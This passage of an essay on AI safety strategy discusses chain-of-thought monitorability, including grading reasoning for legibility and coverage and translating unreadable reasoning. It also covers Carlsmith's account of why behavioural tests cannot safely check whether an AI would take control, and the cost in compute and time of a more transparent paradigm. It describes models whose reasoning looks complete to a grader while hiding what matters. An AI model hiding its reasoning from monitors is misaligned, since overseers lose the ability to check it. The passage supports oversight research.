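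The measuring takes little effort. The paper proposes that an ordinary language model grade the reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Acting on the measurements may put the developer at a disadvantage, because it might have to turn down a more capable or efficient method that its competitors go on to use. As a possible way round this, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. The developer would then have to check that the translation was accurate, which is difficult when nobody can read the original.

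The roadmap also calls for tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If it can work out a dangerous plan that way, readable text gives little protection. The objection to the bumpers also applies to monitorability scores. If developers keep choosing the checkpoint that scores best, they may end up with a model whose reasoning looks complete to the grader but leaves out what matters.

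### A second line of research

To have an alternative if its whole method turns out to be unsuitable, a developer would need a second line of research, alongside the main one, on systems that people can understand better. None of the measures above provides such an alternative.

In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why behavioural tests may not be enough. Developers can't safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take control and see whether it refuses. They have to predict what it would do from how it behaves in safer situations, and they can't try again if they are wrong. Understanding how the system thinks would make the prediction more reliable.

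Carlsmith describes three routes to such transparency. In "open agency", developers build a more transparent agent out of components that remain black boxes. For example, one model might write a plan that people can check before another carries it out. Interpretability research makes the networks themselves easier to understand. A "new paradigm" would replace current machine learning with a way of building AI that makes transparency easier. He expects that controlling the motives of advanced AI will take significant scientific progress, which he hopes AI labour will speed up.

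A second programme on open agency or interpretability needn't fall behind in capability, because it can work with the company's newest models. The developer could adopt its results late with little or no retraining, or by converting the architecture (depth 4) if researchers found a more transparent component. The drawbacks are mostly the researchers it needs and some loss of performance, since a system is slower when it has to wait for people to check its plans. But if the company's models can't do dangerous work in a form that people understand, neither route will solve the problem.

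A new paradigm (depth 6) is a different matter. Imagine a programme with 5% of a company's computing power. If the method proves necessary, the company can give it the other 95%, so a shortage of chips need not hold it back for long. What the company can't fix by reassigning chips is a method that needs more computation for the same capability. If it needs *k* times as much, and the computing power used for frontier models grows fourfold each year (an assumption), the new system will be behind the old one by

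ln *k* / ln 4 years

For a method that needs ten times as much computation, that is about 20 months. Full-scale training also takes time. In the earlier example of a deep change, retraining and testing took 22 weeks, which would leave only eight weeks of the average American lead over China. The new method could then need at most about 1.2 times (4^(8/52)) as much computation as the old one. Even MIRI never expected the alternative it was looking for to be as efficient as ordinary machine learning.

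Google Translate is the closest precedent for a small programme taking over from the main one. Schuster's team could show on the full task that its prototype was already more accurate than the existing system. But the safety of a small system isn't enough to show that its method will stay safe, or keep improving, with twenty times the computation.

Still, a second programme could save some of the time that a late change would take. The company would have people who knew the method, working software, and experiments at several sizes from which to estimate *k*. If *k* stayed near ten, its managers would know years in advance that they couldn't switch during a race. They would need an arrangement like Pachocki's common limit on capability, which could allow time for a method that is 20 months behind to catch up.
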